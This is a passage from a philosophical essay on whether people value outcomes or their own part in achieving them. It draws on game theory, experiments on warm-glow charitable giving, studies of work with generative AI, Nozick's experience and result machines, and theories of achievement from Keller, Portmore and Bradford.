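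Pleasure can also depend on taking part. Scanlon points out that happiness includes enjoying doing things, and that the activity is then an essential part of the good, not just a way to produce a sensation. Someone who wants to enjoy gardening won't get that enjoyment from a garden someone else has planted, even if sitting in it is pleasant.

### Games and the efficient route

The philosopher Bernard Suits's account of games explains why a stranger cannot win one for somebody else. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He used the term "prelusory goal" for a game's end state, described without mentioning the game. In golf, this is the ball being in the hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that state, and players accept them because doing so makes the game possible.

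A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, in as few strokes as possible. Carrying the ball there and dropping it in would be more efficient, but the golfer would gain nothing by it, because a ball in a hole is of no use to anybody. If a stranger drops the ball in, the prelusory goal of having the ball in the hole is achieved, but the golfer gets none of what made that goal worth pursuing.

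The golfer's own contribution is not enough either. A runner who leaves the track, cuts across the grass and reaches the finishing line first has done all the running herself, but she has not won the race. Winning requires contributing in a particular way, so it is a more demanding goal than "*E*, and I helped".

An outcome can still be worth having when it is reached by a more efficient route. An angler who fishes with a rod and a hand-tied fly could get more trout with a net, and the trout would taste the same. A stranger with a net can meet his goal if he wants dinner, but nobody else can meet it if he wants to catch a trout with a fly himself. A professional golfer who plays only to pay her mortgage would be just as satisfied if an aunt paid it.

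A football supporter wants her team to win under the rules, so a bribed referee would spoil the win for her. But she does not need to play herself, and she may still say "we won" afterwards. Her goal is about a comprehensive outcome in which other people play the important parts.

Games show that some goals are not only about outcomes, but they are a poor model for goals such as ending a famine. If a relief worker left the trucks idle and carried the grain on his back because he enjoyed the challenge, people would rightly be angry with him for treating the famine as a game. Suits also suggested that games are what people would have left to do if all their needs were met, but his definition of a game does not depend on that.

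### Whether every goal includes the person

Some people might argue that all goals are participation goals, even when they don't look like it, because aiming is different from wishing. I can wish for rain, but I can't aim at it unless there is something I could do to bring it about. Since agency goals are things that people aim at, perhaps the goal of ending a famine is really the goal of helping to end it. Robert Nozick imagined a result machine that would produce any result a person would have produced. It seems unappealing to many people, perhaps for a similar reason.

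The argument confuses what someone does in pursuing an aim with what they are aiming for. Suppose a woman is digging through the rubble of a collapsed house to get her neighbour out. Her aim guides her digging, and she would not have that aim if she were only standing across the street, hoping. But when a firefighter lifts the neighbour out from the other side, the woman stops digging because her neighbour is out, which is what she was digging for.

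If every goal included the person's own participation, Sen's distinction would also be empty, because no one could have realized success without instrumental success. That alone does not prove the view wrong, since some distinctions are empty. The trouble is that the view implies that the political prisoner who hears in her cell that her country is independent has not had her goal met.

Even Keleher, who thinks Sen's notion of realized success is too broad, allows that a lucky result may realize the person's objectives. Someone who thinks every goal includes the person's own part in achieving it has to deny that. The prisoner's hoping did nothing to bring independence about, so they can't avoid this by counting her hoping as a small part in the result.

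Another objection is that the view makes altruism self-regarding. If a doctor's goal is always that *she* cures her patients, she fails whenever a colleague cures one first. She would have a reason to be sorry about the recovery, and perhaps to keep interesting cases to herself. Her patients would matter to her partly as opportunities to achieve her goal. Anderson makes the same kind of complaint about Arjuna, that he cares about his own sin and not about his relatives' suffering.

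A natural reply is that people can want to help without wanting credit. An anonymous donor may want to be one of the people who helped, even though nobody will thank them. The donor's goal mentions the donor, but it does not follow that they are vain or acting for their own benefit. Bernard Williams, who devised the case of Jim, discussed a similar charge, which he called "moral self-indulgence". He thought that a person could refuse to do something terrible without being self-indulgent, as long as their concern was not mainly with themselves.

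This reply is right about credit but does not fully answer the objection. An anonymous donor who is disappointed that somebody else has already fed the hungry does not want praise, but something is still wrong with the disappointment. It would be worse if the donor hoped for another famine to have a chance to help.

Most people who want to help want something closer to "if these people need help, I will do my share". On this reading, a stranger who feeds everyone first leaves the would-be helper with nothing to do but does not defeat their goal, because nobody needs help any more.

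Sometimes, though, people reasonably want to do their share even when the result is assured without their help. Imagine that a village clears its stream every spring, and one man arrives after his neighbours have finished. The stream is as clean as it would have been if he had come on time. He may still feel that he has not done what he meant to do, because he wanted to do some of the work and has left it all to them. His goal includes his own part, but it is not selfish.

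Whether the goal of achieving something oneself should influence a decision depends on the decision. Sen allows that concerns about one's own agency may rightly be left out when public officials make social policy. A minister in charge of famine relief may want to be the one who ends the famine, but that gives her no good reason to turn away a charity that could end it sooner. Such a goal can count for more in private life. A daughter can decline a caterer's offer because she wants to cook her father's birthday dinner herself, even if the caterer's food would be better.

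### Goals with separable parts

It is more plausible that many goals are mixed. The person wants the result and also wants to have played a part in it, so the result alone would partly satisfy them. The adopted child's birth parents are like this, and so are many teachers, campaigners and scientists. On this view, a goal is outcome-only if the person gives no weight to their own part, and it is a participation goal, such as winning a race, if the result is worth nothing to them without that part.

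The weight can be estimated by adapting a method that health economists call the standard gamble, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a risky one. Suppose the person can hand a task to a stranger who is certain to succeed, or attempt it herself with probability *q* of success. If she tries and fails, nobody else will get another chance. Give the result with her part in it a value of 1, failure a value of 0, and the result without her part a value of *w*. The gamble is worth

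*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*,

and handing over the task is worth *w*. So the value of *q* at which she finds the two options equally good tells us *w*, and the weight of her own part is 1 − *w*.

If the man with the village hall would rather raise the money himself as long as he had more than an 80% chance of succeeding, then *w* is 0.8 and his own part has a weight of 0.2. For a parent with a sick child, *w* should be 1, because no decent parent would accept even a small extra risk to the child to be the one who found the cure. For someone who wants to win a race, *w* is 0, because any chance of winning is better than a stranger's victory, which is no substitute.

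These numbers depend on treating failure as worth nothing, but some people value having tried. If the man would be proud of an honest attempt that raised only £10,000, he will accept a lower chance of success, and the calculation will exaggerate how much he cares about having a part in the result. People may also be wrong about what they would choose. Experiments on charitable giving have tried to measure how much people care about having a part in the result by using real money and letting somebody else's gift replace the participant's own.

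The example of the sick child suggests that the weight should depend on who would suffer if the project failed. If the man failed, his neighbours would also have to put up with a leaking roof, so they might reasonably object to a weight of 0.2. But whether to raise money for his own roof would be up to him. A person can therefore want equally to take part in two projects and be right to act on that wish in only one.

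People with a mixed goal can value the result and their own part in achieving it separately, but they cannot always get them separately. The result can happen without their help, and they succeed in helping to achieve it only if it happens. They also have to contribute before someone else achieves it, because once a stranger has ended a disease, nobody else can help to end it.

For some goals, people will have another chance to contribute. The man who was late to clear the stream can come next spring, and a teacher whose pupil learned to read at home will have other pupils. But a disease can be eradicated only once. If the biologist wanted to help end it and none of her work contributed to the drug, the AI system has given her the result she wanted but left her no way to help bring it about.

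## Experiments that separate wanting a result from wanting to produce it

In ordinary life, it is hard to tell whether people want a result or want to produce it themselves. A £20 gift to a food bank helps fill its shelves and also makes the giver one of the people who filled them. Economists have separated these two wishes by keeping the result the same, changing who produces it, and observing what people do with real money.

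### A charity that gets $10 either way

In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (Crumpler and Grossman, 2008), participants' gifts could not change how much a charity received. Each participant got $10 and picked one of ten charities, such as the American Red Cross or Doctors Without Borders, and the experimenters promised that charity $10. Participants could also give it some of their own money, but this reduced the experimenters' donation by the same amount. If a participant gave $2, the charity got $2 from her and $8 from the experimenters, and she went home with $8. In the last of the six sessions, the participant's money and the promised donation were each $15.

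The experiment was a test of a theory by the economist James Andreoni, in which a donor's satisfaction can depend on three things:

*u*(*x*, *G*, *g*).

Here *x* is the money the donor keeps, *G* is the total the charity receives, and *g* is the donor's own gift. Andreoni called the satisfaction from *g* itself *warm glow*. A donor with an outcome-only goal cares about *g* only because it raises *G*. In this experiment *G* never changes, so giving costs such a donor money and achieves nothing. Anyone who understands the rules and gives anyway must have a reason other than raising *G*.

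Of the 144 participants, 102 showed afterwards that they had understood the rules, and 57% of those 102 had given some of their money. The average gift among the 102 was 21% of a person's money, counting those who gave nothing, and more than a third among those who gave.

A giver's $4 did go to the charity as part of its $10, but the experimenters would have supplied that $4 if she had kept it. She was in much the same position as the woman who phoned the fire brigade while her neighbour stood ready to call.

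Some givers may have been confused. Someone who cares only about the charity's total does best by giving nothing, so if they misunderstand the rules, their only possible mistake is to give. Excluding people who failed the check partly addresses this problem. From the third session on, the experimenters also added a short quiz to the decision sheet, asking how much a charity would receive if someone gave it $4. Among people who understood the rules, 77% gave in the first two sessions and 51% gave in the later ones.

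That drop suggests that some of the early givers had not fully understood that their gift would change nothing. But the early group had only 22 people, and unlike the later participants, they could choose to have the charity told their names. About half of the people who had just done the quiz still gave, and the average gift did not fall.

Another worry, which is harder to answer, is that a participant who gives $4 is in effect giving it to the experimenters, because they end up $4 better off and the charity ends up no richer. She may want to be kind to them, or think that they want her to give. Crumpler and Grossman concede this, but point out that participants could also feel pressure to give nothing, since a quiz about pointless gifts might lead them to think that zero is the clever answer.

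*An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) combines Crumpler and Grossman's design with a treatment in which participants can give money only to the experimenters. This is the right comparison because only the amount beyond what people would give the experimenters anyway is evidence that they want a part in helping the charity. Crumpler and Grossman had no such comparison, so some of the 57% who gave in their experiment may just have been helping the researchers. But those who gave nothing may also have wanted a part in the gift, just less than they wanted the $10.

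Crumpler and Grossman compare their figure with those from experiments in which gifts did raise the charity's total. People in those experiments gave between 30% and 50% of their money, so a figure of about 20% suggests that warm glow accounts for a good deal of ordinary giving. But subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much people give because they care about the charity. Suppose a man would give $3 to help the charity and would also give $3 just to take part. If a single $3 gift satisfies both wishes, he may give $3 in either experiment, and the subtraction would wrongly suggest that he does not care about the charity.

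*The Shape of Warm Glow* (Carpenter, 2018) used a real fundraiser to estimate how warm glow changes with the amount given. Among people who said warm glow was their main reason for giving, larger gifts seemed to bring more of it, but each extra dollar added less than the one before. For these donors, giving anything at all mattered a lot compared with giving twice as much.

### When somebody else has already given

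Most results are not fixed in advance, and a gift usually does some good. In such cases, economists look at how people respond when somebody else gives more. For example, a donor has $46 and can buy books for a child, and a foundation has already promised the child $4 worth.

1. Suppose the donor cares only about the child's books and the money she keeps. She is then dividing a total of $50 between the two.
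2. Say that she thinks the best division is $24 for books and $26 for herself. The foundation has covered $4 of the books, so she gives $20.
3. Now take $6 from her and add it to the foundation's gift. She has $40, the foundation gives $10, and the total is still $50.
4. The best division has not changed, so she still wants the child to have $24 worth of books. She gives $14.

Her gift has fallen by exactly the $6 that the foundation added, which economists call complete *crowding out*. If she also cared about her own gift, she might reduce it from $20 to $15 instead of $14. Crowding out would then be 83%, because her gift would have fallen by $5 when the foundation added $6.

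The test works only if the $6 is taken from her own money. If the foundation gave $6 more without taking it from her, she and the child would have $6 more between them. Even if she cared only about the books, she would probably keep part of that gain by reducing her gift, but by less than $6.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, ran this test with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child whose home had burned. The student could give money for books, which the American Red Cross delivered to the child. No one else was giving the children books, so each student knew exactly what the child would get. Each student made six decisions with different amounts of money, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random. The average gift was $20.82.

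The researchers measured crowding out twice, once when the foundation gave little and once when it gave a lot. In about one in eight decisions, students gave nothing or everything, which distorts the estimates because they could not go below zero or above the full amount. The second row of the table corrects for this.

| | Foundation's gift rises from $4 to $10 | Foundation's gift rises from $28 to $34 |
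|---|---|---|
| Fall in the student's gift per extra dollar | 94 cents | 77 cents |
| The same, with the correction | 97 cents | 82 cents |

The students behaved almost exactly as if they cared only about the books when the foundation gave little, but they kept up some of their own giving when it gave a lot. The difference between the two corrected figures narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. The contrast was clearer when the students' own money stayed at $40. An extra dollar from the foundation then reduced their gifts by 64 cents at the low level and by about 42 cents at the high one.

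This is probably because the first few dollars matter most to the child. Once the child has many books, another one adds less, but the donor's satisfaction from having given some of them doesn't decline in the same way. The wish to play a part in helping is therefore clearest when other people have already met most of the need.

To estimate how strong that wish was, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted a formula to the students' choices:

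*U* = (1 − *α* − *β*) ln *x* + *α* ln *G* + *β* ln *g*.

Here *x*, *G* and *g* are defined as before, *α* is the weight on the child's books, and *β* is the weight on the student's own gift. For the whole group, the best-fitting values were 0.594 for *α* and 0.021 for *β*, so the students' own gifts got about 3% of the weight they put on giving. On individual estimates, 37 students cared only about the books, 33 cared about both the books and their own gift, and 8 cared only about their own gift. The other 7 made choices too extreme to classify.

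The effect of a 3% weight depends on how much other people give. If a student has $40 and the average weights, and the foundation gives $4, the formula predicts that she will give about $23, only about 40 cents more than if she had no interest in her own part. If the foundation gives $62, the child's needs no longer give her a reason to add anything, but the formula still predicts a gift of about $7.

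That last figure is an illustration of the formula, not a measurement. The foundation never gave more than $34 in the experiment, and the logarithm makes giving nothing infinitely bad for anyone who cares even slightly about their own gift. Real people who care that little might well give nothing.

Still, the example helps explain how more than half of Crumpler and Grossman's participants could give when it made no difference, while the average student in Pittsburgh cared so little about taking part. Crumpler and Grossman fixed the charity's total, which removed the main reason for giving, so even a weak wish to take part could show. In Pittsburgh, students had to weigh that wish against a child's need for books. The share of people who had the wish at all was similar, at 57% in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment and 48% in Pittsburgh.

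Both groups were American students giving to good causes. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn against assuming that all giving is alike, and they expect their estimates to apply better to other humanitarian charities than to, say, a person's old university.

Crowding out is much weaker outside the laboratory. Crumpler and Grossman cite a review in which a dollar of government spending reduced private donations by between half a cent and 35 cents. The economists David Ribar and Mark Wilhelm suggest that when a charity has many donors, people who care only about its total leave the giving to others. Those who still give are mostly people who want to give, and they have little reason to stop when the government contributes. Crowding out may also be weak because many donors don't know how much the government gives.

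### Betting on oneself

Nobody in these experiments had to risk the result to help produce it. The students in Pittsburgh gave money, and the more they gave, the more books the child got. The man with the village hall had a harder choice, because he could either let a stranger do the job with certain success or make a riskier attempt himself.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants win money by betting either on themselves to answer a quiz question correctly or on a partner to answer a different one. The researchers separately asked participants how likely they thought each answer was to be right. A participant who gives herself a 60% chance and her partner a 65% chance should bet on her partner if she cares only about the money.

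Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Based on their own estimates of their chances, they would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves. Overconfidence cannot easily explain this, because the comparison uses participants' own beliefs about their chances, even if those beliefs were wrong. Modesty might explain some of it, if participants reported less confidence than they had.

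Owens and colleagues describe this as a preference for control, but a person can control a choice without having a part in the result. Every participant controlled the choice of bet. A woman who bets on her partner has decided how to try to win the money, but it is the partner's answer that wins it. If she bets on herself and gets the question wrong, she had control throughout, but there is no win for her to have a part in.

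People may also want control because they expect it to get them a better result. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, describe an experiment by Randolph Sloof and Ferdinand von Siemens in which people paid to choose between two identical lotteries. The choice could not affect their chances, but Sloof and von Siemens argued that people paid because they thought it could. Someone who pays for that reason wants to win, and may not care about helping to bring the win about.

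### Paying for one's own answer

Lübbecke and Schnedler designed their experiment to rule out this explanation. They paired 604 students at the University of Paderborn in Germany. One student in each pair tried to solve a logic puzzle for a bonus. The other, the observer, could pay to replace the solver's answer with the correct one, but didn't know whether the solver's answer was already right. The solver then learned whether their own answer was correct and could pay 10 cents to reject any replacement.

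The 225 solvers who had the right answer knew that the replacement was the same and would earn the same bonus, so they had no reason to reject it if they cared only about the bonus. Yet 49 of them (22%) paid to keep their own.

Solvers who rejected the replacement paid 10 cents to tie the bonus more closely to their own work. A solver who accepts the replacement gets the bonus whether or not her own answer was right, while one who rejects it gets the bonus only if her answer was right. Under the but-for test, rejecting the replacement makes the bonus depend on her.

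Some of the 49 might have pressed the wrong button. To check, Lübbecke and Schnedler offered participants two ways of receiving their pay that were identical except that one cost 10 cents more. Only about 3.5% chose the more expensive one. In later sessions they also asked how much solvers would pay to keep their own answer. Those who wanted to keep it would pay €2.10 on average, about a quarter of the bonus.

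The researchers then varied what the observer would find out, to see whether solvers were trying to make an impression:

- When the observer learned only whether the solver had rejected the replacement, 24% rejected it.
- When the observer also learned whether the solver's answer was right, 26% rejected it. These solvers had no need to prove that they were clever, so proving it was probably not the motive.
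- When the observer learned whether the answer was right but not whether the solver had rejected the replacement, 14% rejected it.

The fall from 26% to 14% suggests that some solvers wanted the observer to know they had stood by their own work, but with about 75 people in each group, the evidence for a difference is fairly weak. The remaining 14% of solvers are the most interesting because they paid for something the observer would never hear about.

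Lübbecke and Schnedler conclude that some people prefer to have produced the solution themselves. But 10 of the 77 solvers with the wrong answer also rejected the replacement, even though that meant losing the bonus if the observer had stepped in. They can't have wanted to be the ones who earned the bonus, since their own answer earned nothing. They may have disliked interference, especially as the instructions used the words "interference" and "resist", or they may not have been paying attention. Some solvers with the right answer probably rejected the replacement for the same reasons, so fewer than 22% may have cared about having produced the result.

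### Working with generative AI

Studies of AI assistance have mostly asked people how they felt about their work, rather than measuring how much they would pay to do it themselves. Asking about feelings is easier, but the answers are harder to interpret.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some participants did the first task with ChatGPT and the second alone, while others did both alone. Participants rated their motivation, boredom and sense of control, and independent judges scored the work.

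People who used ChatGPT did better on the first task, but the benefit did not carry over to the second. When they went back to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune (2025). Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that they also felt more in control when they no longer had the AI.

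People's motivation dropped when they got the work back from AI, and contrast is a simpler explanation for this than resentment at losing their part in the work. Writing an email from scratch is more tedious for someone who has just watched ChatGPT write one in seconds. Contrast would also explain why people became more bored, and why they felt more in control but less interested. If they had mainly missed having a part in the work, they should have enjoyed the second task more.

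The participants also had little reason to care whether the tasks succeeded. A good performance review could help a manager who wants a struggling employee to improve, but someone writing a review for an online experiment probably has no such goal. The study is therefore some evidence of how AI changes the enjoyment of a task, but much weaker evidence of what people want from their own projects.

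Comparing AI with working alone also doesn't show whether AI differs from other kinds of help. The second email might have been just as dull if a talented colleague had drafted the first. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, a registered experiment, is set up to compare AI with human help by randomly assigning people to design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another participant, then measuring their intrinsic motivation.

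How the work is divided also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares several ways for writers to work with AI, and more than one saved time. But writers who had a passive role in the early creative stage could end up less satisfied and produce worse work, and these effects could be greatest for the better writers. This fits the idea that choosing and planning are a larger part of a project than carrying it out.

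However, it is unclear whether the writers were unhappy about having too small a part, because the work was also worse, and that could bother a writer who cares only about the text. The substitution test requires the result to stay the same, as it did in the puzzle experiment. To apply it here, researchers would need to find writers whose work was just as good when the AI did the creative part and check whether they were still less satisfied.

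Other studies are more encouraging about AI. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater employee engagement, partly because employees found their work more meaningful and had more confidence in their creativity. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation.

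These findings need not conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who measured motivation after people had stopped using AI, while much of the other research concerns people who were still using it. The goals also differ. Nobody else can learn calculus for a student who wants to understand it, so she still has to do the learning when an AI tutor explains a step. But when an AI system writes an email, the sender has hardly anything to do except read it.

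Enjoyment, meaning and motivation are also different from pride in a result or a sense that it is one's own. A consultant might enjoy writing a report with an AI system but feel no pride in it, or hate writing one alone and still be proud of it decades later. Researchers who want to know whether AI is taking away people's sense of achievement should therefore ask how people feel about the result as well as how they felt while working on it.

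### Feeling that one has contributed

People can feel that they have contributed to something without having done so. Crumpler and Grossman describe an earlier experiment by Grossman, Catherine Eckel and Rachel Johnston that comes close to showing this. Some participants started with $18 while their chosen charity had $2, and others started with $15 while the charity had $5. In one version, the researchers told participants only these amounts. In the other, the researchers told them that they had started with $20 and that a tax had moved $2 or $5 of it to the charity.

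The money was the same in both versions, but participants who knew about the tax reduced their giving by the full amount of any increase in it, while those who did not know about it made no reduction. Crumpler and Grossman read this as evidence of warm glow, since people who knew about the tax seem to have counted it as their own giving. Yet these people had not decided to pay the tax and could not have refused, so if a person's own part in a result has to be purposive, as Keleher argues, paying it did not give them one.

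An AI system could produce the same feeling without anyone intending it. Suppose the man with the village hall used an agent that asked for his approval before every letter, and he always gave it after a glance. He would feel much more involved than he did after typing two lines, but the letters would be the same and he would understand no more about them.

People can also contribute without knowing it. The biologist's failed trials might have helped the AI system design its drug, and if she never learned this, a survey of how much she felt she had contributed would underestimate her contribution.

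People can contribute and be glad they did even if contributing was not one of their considered goals. Crumpler and Grossman's participants had only just been given the $10 and had no plans that depended on it. An experimenter could test how considered their gifts were by contacting the givers a week later, reminding them that the charity would have got $10 anyway, and offering them their money back. Those who refused would be much more likely to have had contributing as a considered goal than those who accepted.

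People's own explanations may not show whether they object to an outcome or to not having produced it themselves. Lübbecke and Schnedler note that turning down a good outcome just because somebody else chose it can look childish, so people have a reason to pretend they object to the outcome itself. A manager who wants to have written the plan herself may look for mistakes in a colleague's version and sincerely believe that the mistakes are what bother her.

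The experiments may also miss goals that people hold very deeply. Ten dollars or a logic puzzle cannot stand in for a project someone has worked on for twenty years, and it would be strange to care much about personally giving books to a child whose house had just burned down. One of the 37 students in Pittsburgh who cared only about the books might have been halfway through writing a novel and unwilling to let anyone else finish it.

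## What a person's own part is worth

The experiments show that some people will pay to have produced a result themselves. This doesn't show that they get something worth paying for, since people also buy lottery tickets and extended warranties. If instrumental success has a value that realized success lacks, the size of that value matters too, because a person who insists on doing something herself may do it worse than someone else would have.

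A person's own part in achieving her goal could be good for her, meaning her life goes better because she played it. It could also be good in itself, meaning the world is better for it even if her life is not. Suppose a composer ruins her health and her marriage to finish a symphony. Someone might think it splendid that she wrote it and still think she would have had a better life as a piano teacher. Most arguments about achievement concern what is good for the person.

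### Nozick's three machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined three machines, each supplying something the one before it lacked. The first, the experience machine, stimulates a woman's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside she does not know they are unreal. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

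The transformation machine deals with the worry about what sort of person someone in the tank would be. It could make her brave, kind or witty, as long as she was still herself. But Nozick thought nobody would use it to become the person they wished to be and then climb into the tank, where a brave person would never rescue anybody. So he added the result machine, which produces in the world any result she would have produced. If she would have written a novel, the novel appears in the shops. The machine also adds her share to joint activities. If she would have pulled on a rope with nine other people, it adds a pull as strong as hers would have been.

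Refusing the experience machine is no evidence that people value their own part in achieving their goals, because someone who cared only about outcomes would refuse it too. A political prisoner who wants her country's independence does not want to dream that it is independent. The result machine is a better test because it leaves the world as she would have made it and removes only her part in making it. It gives her realized success without instrumental success. Nozick still found it disturbing. He wrote that the worst thing about these machines was "their living of our lives for us", and suggested that perhaps people want to live in contact with reality, noting that "live" is an active verb.

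He said "perhaps", and he spent only a few sentences on the result machine. The intuition against using it is real, but it supports less than it seems to. The machine never does better than the woman would have done, so she gains nothing from it except some free time. If she cares even slightly about her own part, she should turn it down. Her refusal therefore shows at most that her part is worth more than nothing. It can't settle whether she should refuse a machine that would cure a disease she could not cure.

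The result machine also takes over everything at once. A man might be horrified by a machine that lived his whole life for him but delighted with one that did only his tax return. And the machine can't make it true that the woman wrote the novel. If she wants to be a novelist, that gives her a good reason to refuse the machine, but the reason has no bearing on how famines should end.

Habit may also partly explain her refusal to use the result machine. Suppose she learned that one had been doing everything for her for ten years, and that she could switch it off and do the same things herself with more effort. If she would leave it running, her original refusal came partly from attachment to the life she already had. Many people would probably want to take over their friendships themselves but let the machine keep taking care of the drains.

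### When getting what one wants is enough

According to desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants comes true. She does not need to feel satisfied or to have helped bring it about. If she has an outcome-only goal, her own part adds nothing to the value of reaching it. If she has a participation goal, her own part counts because it is some of what she wants. If she has a mixed goal, her own part counts as much as she wants it to.

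This position is attractive because it doesn't imply that a busy mother missed out on something good by hiring a plumber. It can also explain why people dislike the result machine without assuming that activity has any special value, since the machine would leave all of their participation goals unmet.

On a simple desire theory, a person's own part loses its value once he stops wanting it. If a man who used to want to build things gets used to machines building them and no longer minds, the theory implies that he has lost nothing. A defender can say that only the desires he would have after careful reflection count, but he might reflect carefully and still not mind. Nozick rejected this approach in *The Examined Life* (1989). He argued that connection to reality, which for him included changing it and creating new things, matters whether or not people want it, and that they want it because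 it matters.

Examples can't easily settle how much a person's own part is worth. When readers are given an example of someone who has lost interest in doing things, they suspect that something else is wrong with him, such as depression. If he is described as cheerful, sociable and busy enjoying music, the feeling that he is missing a great deal gets weaker.

### Keller on effort, and Portmore on sacrifice

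The philosopher Simon Keller argued in 2004 that achieving a goal is in itself good for a person, whatever the goal is. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, explains Keller's terms. To have a goal, and not merely a desire, a person must intend to put some effort into reaching it. To achieve it, she must reach it at least partly through her own efforts. Suppose a man starts a company to get rich and it goes bankrupt, but then his uncle leaves him millions. He has the wealth he was striving for, but he has not achieved his goal, so on Keller's account he misses the benefit of achieving it.

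On this view, instrumental success has a value that realized success alone does not. Keller also held that the more productive effort a person puts into a goal, meaning effort that helps bring about the result, the more she benefits from achieving it. The biologist's twenty years would count for a great deal, but only if her work led to the drug.

Keller accepts that a person's life will then go best, in this respect, if she chooses goals that she will achieve and that take as much effort as possible. Portmore finds that hard to believe. Suppose he could read all of Hemingway or all of Tolstoy with equal profit, but Hemingway's books are shorter and there are more of them, so he would have to make more trips to the library. The extra trips are productive effort, since he can't read the books without them, but they are no reason to choose Hemingway. Nor, other things being equal, is there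 any point in doing simple sums on paper when a calculator would do. By the same reasoning, the man with the village hall would gain nothing by addressing 900 envelopes himself just because it takes longer.

But Portmore thinks Keller was partly right. He compares two men who want the same thing equally badly. Abe believes he must press a button on his television remote once to get it, while Bert believes he must press one for an hour every day for a year. Bert seems to have more to lose if he doesn't get it. Portmore's explanation is that the harm of failing depends on how much a person has given up. Of two athletes who train equally hard for an Olympic medal, one loves training and is happy away from home, while the other hates it and misses his children. Failing would be worse for the second man.

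Portmore concludes that it is good for a person when her sacrifices turn out not to have been for nothing. This benefit can at most make up for the sacrifice, so nobody has a reason to make sacrifices in order to redeem them later. That limit avoids the problem with the library trips, and it also makes the value of a person's own part modest.

So it matters when someone else takes over. If an AI system had ended the disease with a drug before the biologist began, she would have had no sacrifice to redeem. If the same drug came after she had worked for twenty years, it could leave her with a real loss. Portmore judges how far a sacrifice has been redeemed by how worthwhile the person would have thought it if she had known both the outcome and how much her sacrifice would contribute to it. If the biologist had known that a drug was coming anyway and that her work would contribute nothing to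 it, she would presumably have gone home for dinner more often.

In the biologist's case, everybody gets well, but she may have contributed nothing. Portmore describes the reverse. Dr. Smith neglects her family for most of her adult life to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one but has a heart attack on her way to publish it, and a stranger destroys the only records, so nobody gets well. Portmore counts Smith's sacrifices as unredeemed, since she wanted to cure people and not just to find a cure.

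A sacrifice can also do good that the person never planned. Portmore imagines a father who works a second job to pay for his daughter's education. She dies before college, and he and his wife use the money for a more comfortable retirement, so his work was not entirely in vain. If the field workers whom the biologist trained are now treating other diseases, her work may not have been entirely in vain either, even if it contributed nothing to the drug.

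### Bradford on difficulty

In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post about her book *Achievement*, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product can be worthless. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement even though standing on top does nobody any good, whereas taking a helicopter there is not. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes someone who struggles towards a goal with no idea what he is doing.

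A competent process does not have to be reliable. Bradford allows a good deal of luck and gives the development of penicillin as an example. Portmore calls Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin a windfall, because it happened when mould got into bacterial cultures that he had failed to protect. They may both be right, since finding the mould was luck, but turning it into a medicine took years of skilled work by people who knew what they were trying to do.

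Bradford uses perfectionism to explain how difficulty, which people usually avoid, can make something good. Perfectionism is the theory that a good human life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example, and Bradford adds the will. Difficult things take effort, which exercises the will, and doing them competently exercises reason. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, on Bradford's theory exercising the two together is worth more than exercising them separately. Someone who spends the morning on a task that takes only willpower and the afternoon on one that takes only reason gets less out of the day than someone who uses both on a single hard project.

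A valuable product adds to an achievement's value, but Bradford (2012) argued in *The Value of Achievements* that it does not account for all of that value, even when the product is a cure for cancer. A reviewer gives the example of a magic pill that gives someone all the knowledge she would have gained by writing a dissertation. She would know as much as someone who wrote one, but she would have missed something.

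Bradford's standard is much higher than Sen's. The woman who phoned the fire brigade had instrumental success, but phoning was easy, so it was not an achievement. The same is true of the man who raised £40,000 by typing two lines. If Bradford is right, cases like these lack most of what makes a person's own part valuable, even though the person took part and the result depended on it.

An obvious objection is that people could then improve their lives by making everything harder. Washing clothes by hand is difficult, but that is no reason to do it. Bradford replies that people do choose such things in their free time, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily buy better. She also says that difficulty is not the most important value, and that most people have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry. That reply works for someone with a job and a family, but less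 well for a retired man with nothing else to do, whose life would apparently be a little better if he washed his clothes by hand.

The reviewer raises a different problem, which is that some poets seem to write superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with no effort and not much practice. Bradford can reply that nearly everyone else would find these poems difficult to write, but that is irrelevant if the value lies in actually using one's will. The poet's relation to her poems still seems worth having, which suggests that some of the value comes from having made a thing with understanding, whether or not it was hard.

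Portmore points out that, on a perfectionist view, trying can be good for a person whether or not she succeeds. A climber who turns back 100 metres below the summit may have used as much will and reason as one who reaches it. If Portmore is right, part of what Bradford values comes from attempting difficult things, and people can have it without instrumental success.

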